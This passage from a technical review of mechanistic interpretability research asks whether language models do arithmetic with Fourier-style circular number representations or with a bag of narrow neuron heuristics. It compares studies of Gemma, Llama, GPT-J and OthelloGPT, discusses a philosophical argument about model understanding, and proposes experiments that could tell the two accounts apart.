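Within the same medium, the directions for addition worked fairly well for subtraction and vice versa, with an average of 77% of the effect of the operation's own directions. Directions for the same operation kept only 53% of the effect when transferred between text and images. This rose to 91% when Juan and colleagues rotated and rescaled the changes from one medium to fit the other. The numbers therefore form nearly the same shape in both media, but the shape for images is smaller and has a different orientation.

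This similarity could arise just because the model is about to write the same digit. To check, they divided each set of 22 directions into nine that the output layer uses to choose between digits and 13 that it can't read. After alignment between conditions, those 13 directions still identified the right number among 20 candidates 75.5% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. But changing only these directions produced another problem's full answer in 3% to 6% of cases.

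The hidden directions affect the following digit. In one experiment, the nine readable directions came from a problem with the answer 52 and the hidden ones from a problem with the answer 57. The model still wrote 5 first. At the next step, with no further changes, 7 was its top choice in 77.6% of such cases. Gemma 4 12B therefore already holds information about the second digit while it writes the first, and later layers retrieve it through attention.

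This is consistent with the lookahead rule, because the second digit of a two-digit answer is only one place ahead. Testing longer answers could show whether the model also prepares digits further ahead.

Layer 43 is close to the output, so the results concern how the model stores a finished number, not how it adds or subtracts. The same arrangement appeared when Gemma 4 12B only had to repeat a number from the prompt. The model may convert the results of different calculations into one common form, even if it reaches them by different methods. Juan and colleagues report the same main findings in a second multimodal model, Ministral 3 14B, but did not run these tests on multiplication.

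In Llama 3.1 8B, the 11 directions closest to Fourier features recovered 84% of the full effect on the answer, compared with 23% in Gemma 4 12B. Gemma may still use circles in the earlier layers, where it does the calculation, but a few circles don't capture most of layer 43's representation of the number the model is about to output.

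## Whether heuristics and algorithm are rival descriptions

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models do arithmetic without an algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models add using an algorithm based on trigonometry. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, so the disagreement can't come only from differences between models. The table compares the main studies of pretrained models.

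| Study and model | Prompts | Unit of analysis | Causal test | Claimed mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues: GPT-2-XL, fine-tuned on sums | Worded sums, operands up to 260 | Waves in layer outputs | Filter waves out of all layers | Slow waves give the size, fast waves the remainders |
| Nikankin and colleagues: Llama 3 8B and three others | Bare problems in four operations, operands up to 300 | Single neurons | Switch off neurons whose rules fit the prompt | Bag of heuristics |
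| Kantamneni and Tegmark: mainly GPT-J | Sums with an instruction, operands up to 99 | A nine-coordinate helix, then neurons | Patch in fitted helices | Clock algorithm |
| Ameisen and colleagues: Claude 3.5 Haiku | Sums such as "calc: 36+59=" | Features of a transcoder | Reverse groups of features | Parallel paths for rough size and last digit |
| Feucht and colleagues: Llama 3.1 8B | Calendar questions, and sums with operands up to 100 | Small sets of directions, then 28 neurons | Swap directions between prompts, remove neurons | Base-10 addition on several circles |

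Even where Nikankin and colleagues studied the same model as Kantamneni and Tegmark, the two teams gave it different problems and measured its neurons at different points. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to a neuron's value before the nonlinear function, while Nikankin and colleagues plotted the value after it. The function suppresses most negative inputs, so it can turn a smooth wave into separate bumps. For example, a neuron that is active only where a wave of period 100 is above 0.6 responds to bands of about 30 numbers, such as 51 to 79 and 151 to 179. On a plot of the neuron's output, these bands look like a range heuristic.

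### One neuron and its neighbours

A neuron that is active when the result ends in 8 is a heuristic if one looks at it alone. Now suppose that a layer has ten such neurons, one for each last digit $d$, and that each adds the position of its digit on the circle of period 10 to the residual stream. For a result $s$, only one of the ten is active, so together they write

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9} [s \text{ ends in } d]\left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{10}\right) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi s}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi s}{10}\right).$$

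The right-hand side is a Fourier feature of period 10. The translation also works in the other direction, because the rule itself is a sum of waves:

$$[s \text{ ends in } 8] = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9}\cos\frac{2\pi k(s-8)}{10}.$$

Apart from a constant, the terms have periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. Four of these five are the fast periods that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL.

The same translation works for 226 − 68 = 158. In Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron for results between 150 and 180. If another neuron favours results ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 fit both rules. Their remainders after division by 50 are 8, 18 and 28, so a rule for remainder 8 leaves only 158. On a circle of period 50, the scores are 1 for 158, 0.31 for 168 and −0.81 for 178. The three rules and the waves therefore give the same answer.

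The last two rules are illustrations. Feucht and colleagues found groups of neurons with periods 10 and 50 in Llama 3.1 8B, but they studied addition, not subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues' program tested remainders only for divisors up to 15, so it could not have labeled any neuron "remainder 8 after division by 50".

The 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B are the best evidence that both descriptions can fit the same parts of a model. One could write each neuron's pattern as a rule. Neuron 8409, for example, responds to seven hours after 06:00, to seven months after June, and to seventeen hours after 16:00, so it seems to follow the last digits 6 and 7. But it also belongs to a group of neurons that writes to the circle of period 10, and the group's combined output points to the position of the sum.

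Small networks provide a precedent. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, Yip and colleagues (2024) found that the MLP in a Pizza network doubles the angle by numerical integration, which approximates an integral by adding many small pieces. Someone who studied only one of the MLP's neurons would learn little about the formula that the neurons compute together.

### What the circles leave out

Any pattern over a finite range of numbers can be written as a sum of enough waves, so the translation into waves is a weak argument by itself. It is informative only when a few waves are enough. A last-digit rule needs waves of at most five periods. A sharp band from 150 to 180 needs many more. Over the numbers from 0 to 300, the slowest wave accounts for only about 22% of the band's variation, and the five slowest together account for about 80%. A neuron can easily produce such a band by cutting off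 part of a slow wave, but then a few waves describe its input and not its output.

Some of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues describe do not obviously fit a scheme of decimal circles. One multiplication neuron responds to multiples of 13, some subtraction neurons respond when the operands are equal, and some division neurons favour a few unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7.

Neurons also fail to fire in some cases that their rules should cover. Nikankin and colleagues describe a neuron that fires for most problems with an even first operand but not for 226 − 68. Even the 28 neurons have such a gap. By Feucht and colleagues' description, neither of the two neurons for period 2 responds to the sum of two odd numbers.

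The important neurons also differ partly between operations. Subtraction requires different steps from addition under any procedure, so this difference is limited evidence against an algorithm. The division results are stronger evidence, because Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix did no better than a polynomial there.

For addition in the Llama models, the dispute is mostly about wording, because the neurons follow narrow rules and many of those rules are parts of a method that represents numbers on a few circles. For multiplication and division, the disagreement is real, because nobody has found a compact scheme that the rules belong to.

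Researchers would have to show that a few waves are enough, and that the model fails without them, to settle the question in favour of the circles. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) showed both for small models trained on modular addition and subtraction in several synthetic languages. The models could still do the task with only the average and five Fourier components of their MLP activations. Removing those components lowered accuracy by 98.7 to 99.6 percentage points. In GPT-J, by comparison, replacing the important neurons with fitted waves kept about 75% of performance.

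Supporters of the heuristics account would need a similar replacement test. Nikankin and colleagues tested their labels by switching neurons off, which shows that the neurons matter but not that the labels describe everything they contribute. A stricter test would replace each neuron's activation with a fixed value when its rule applies and zero otherwise. If the model still answered correctly, the rules would be a sufficient description. Even then, the list of rules might have a shorter description, such as a formula for a circle.

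### When many local rules make an algorithm

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 report posted on the forum LessWrong, raised the same question about a board game. OthelloGPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters, trained on random games of Othello to predict legal moves. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. A short program could apply this rule to every square.

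The network seems to have separate neurons for separate parts of the board. For 75.2% of the 1,036 disc arrangements that make some move legal, the researchers found a neuron in layers 4 to 6 that almost perfectly detected the arrangement, or a small group of arrangements allowing the same move. Other rules are usually right, but not always. One marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's whenever A4 is played and B4 and C4 are occupied, even if one of those squares holds the player's own disc. Later layers then have to correct the mistake.

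The report tentatively concludes that OthelloGPT uses only a bag of independent heuristics, but it does not rule out that the model also uses a compact algorithm. The causal evidence is modest, since switching off the arrangement neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the matching move by only 1.5% on average.

A reader of the report replied that any fast parallel computation looks like this from inside, and gave the example of a circuit that adds binary numbers in a fixed number of steps. A decimal version shows the point. Number the columns of a three-digit sum from the right, let $g_i$ mean that the digits in column $i$ add up to 10 or more, and let $p_i$ mean that they add up to exactly 9. The sum has a fourth digit if

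$$g_3 \ \text{ or }\ (p_3 \text{ and } g_2)\ \text{ or }\ (p_3 \text{ and } p_2 \text{ and } g_1).$$

Separate units can check the three conditions at the same time. For 555 + 448, only the last condition holds. With random digits, it holds in fewer than one in 200 sums, so a researcher who found the unit that checks it might think the unit was a very narrow heuristic. Yet the circuit always adds correctly, and one short rule generates the conditions for numbers of any length.

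The reader therefore proposed that a set of local rules amounts to an algorithm if a short description generates all of them. This seems a better criterion than how single neurons look. A short description can generate a rule for each of the ten last digits, and Arora and colleagues found at least one strong neuron for every last digit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. No one has found such a description for the division neurons that favour 4, 5 and 7.

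Another reader pointed out that a general rule would not save OthelloGPT much work. The network has to check every square in one forward pass, so it would need a copy of the rule for each square anyway. Arithmetic in a single pass has the same constraint, since a layer can't run again on its own output.

Networks can learn more than heuristics from board games. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the chess network Leela internally represents the best future moves, and that in certain positions its choice of move depends on these representations. Researchers therefore have to examine the structure of the task and of the network case by case.

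### Thresholds, categories and datasets

Each study also depends on choices the researchers made, such as Nikankin and colleagues' 60% threshold for labelling a neuron and Kantamneni and Tegmark's decision to include a circle of period 100.

A program that compares neurons with a list of rules can describe them only in terms of those rules, and fitting waves has the same limitation. A more informative test would be to fit both descriptions to the same neurons on some sums, with the same number of adjustable values, and compare their predictions on the remaining sums.

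The choice of prompts matters because of how researchers find circuits. Most automatic methods score every connection in the model on each example, average the scores over the dataset, and keep the connections with the highest averages. They return a single circuit even if the model handles some examples differently from others. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing sums with questions about which object is in which box. The table gives the faithfulness of the circuits they found in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

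| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on sums | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two tasks use different circuits, but the mixed dataset produced one circuit that was faithful to both. Of its connections, 15% were shared with only the circuit for sums, 55% with only the circuit for boxes, and 28% with both. The 0.96 faithfulness of Nikankin and colleagues' circuit for Llama 3 8B therefore doesn't show that the model solves all the problems in the same way.

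Rai and colleagues then varied the wording, complexity or subject of individual tasks and tested whether the circuit for one version worked on another. They compared 136 pairs of versions across four tasks and three models. Circuits worked in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. Only five of the pairs were arithmetic, all in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Circuits worked in both directions for three of these and in one direction for two. In one of those two, the circuit for sums with three operands also worked on sums with two, but the two-operand circuit did not work on sums with three.

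Rai and colleagues found little evidence of separate mechanisms within addition, but their test could easily have missed them. They treated each MLP layer as one component, so the circuits would look the same even if different neurons in the same layer handled different sums, as in the heuristics account.

### Can a group of heuristics amount to understanding?

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that finding heuristics in a language model does not by itself count against understanding. They compare the model to a jury whose members change every day and communicate only through notes left on a table. No juror grasps the whole case, but the jury can still use the notes to reach a sound verdict.

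They use the term "heuristic exclusion fallacy" for the inference that a model's answer can't come from a sound process because the model relies partly on a crude rule. Their example is 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where one path estimates the sum's rough size and another computes its last digit, and neither could find 95 alone. A schoolchild who uses a crude rule has often not understood the problem, because people tend to use one method at a time, but a transformer can run many methods at once and add up their results.

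They also warn against assuming that a model fails to understand whenever a known circuit is inactive, since another circuit may perform the same task. According to Queloz and Beckmann, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 twenty times for a circuit that could perform a task, while discouraging the search from reusing connections. The searches found several working circuits that had little in common.

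On this view, a model understands what it is doing if its answer comes from "sound circuitry", meaning parts that track the structure of the problem well enough to give reliable answers. The circuitry must be present, the problem must activate it correctly, and it must control the answer. A claim that a model understands must also state the range of problems it covers. In one cited case, language models failed to balance parentheses because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

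The argument succeeds against anyone who infers a lack of understanding from the word "heuristic", but it doesn't establish that any particular bag of heuristics is sound. Queloz and Beckmann overstate the case when they say Llama 3.1 8B has "a truly general and reliable algorithm". The model correctly answers only 55% of the month questions that go past December, and the 28 neurons alone are less accurate when both operands are large. By their own standard, Queloz and Beckmann would have to limit the claim to small sums.

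### Tests that could separate the views

Researchers can check whether a model's neurons respond consistently by running it on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. A neuron that works only with the circle of period 10 should respond in the same way when 10 is added to either operand, whereas a neuron with patchy coverage will respond differently in some cases. Counting these exceptions would measure how far the neurons depart from a general scheme, without any threshold for labelling each neuron.

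A general procedure should work across many wordings and subjects, so reuse of the same neurons is some evidence for one. The 28 neurons are used for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. The neurons that Naganna and colleagues found to be shared between digits, words and code also tend to keep similar roles, though less consistently for multiplication than for addition. But reuse alone can't show that a model uses a general procedure rather than heuristics, because a narrow rule such as "the result ends in 8" is just as useful in a word problem.

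A procedure that takes two numbers and returns a third in the same form can be applied to its own result, but neurons that only raise the scores of answers produce nothing a second operation could use. Claude 3.5 Haiku can use the result of 4 + 5 in a multiplication by 3, whereas GPT-NeoX-20B mostly fails with three operands. A good experiment would patch the internal result of one sum into the place of an operand in another. If the model then added it correctly, the result would have to be a reusable number and not just a higher score for one answer.

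Predicting a model's errors in advance may be the clearest way to tell the two accounts apart. Weakening one circle should cause mistakes of a particular size wherever the model depends on it. For instance, removing the two neurons for period 2 moved probability towards neighbouring months. Patchy heuristics should produce isolated failures, where the model gets one sum wrong and similar sums right. Nikankin and colleagues compared successes and failures only after the fact. A better test would use the labels or the circles to list the sums a model will get wrong before running it.
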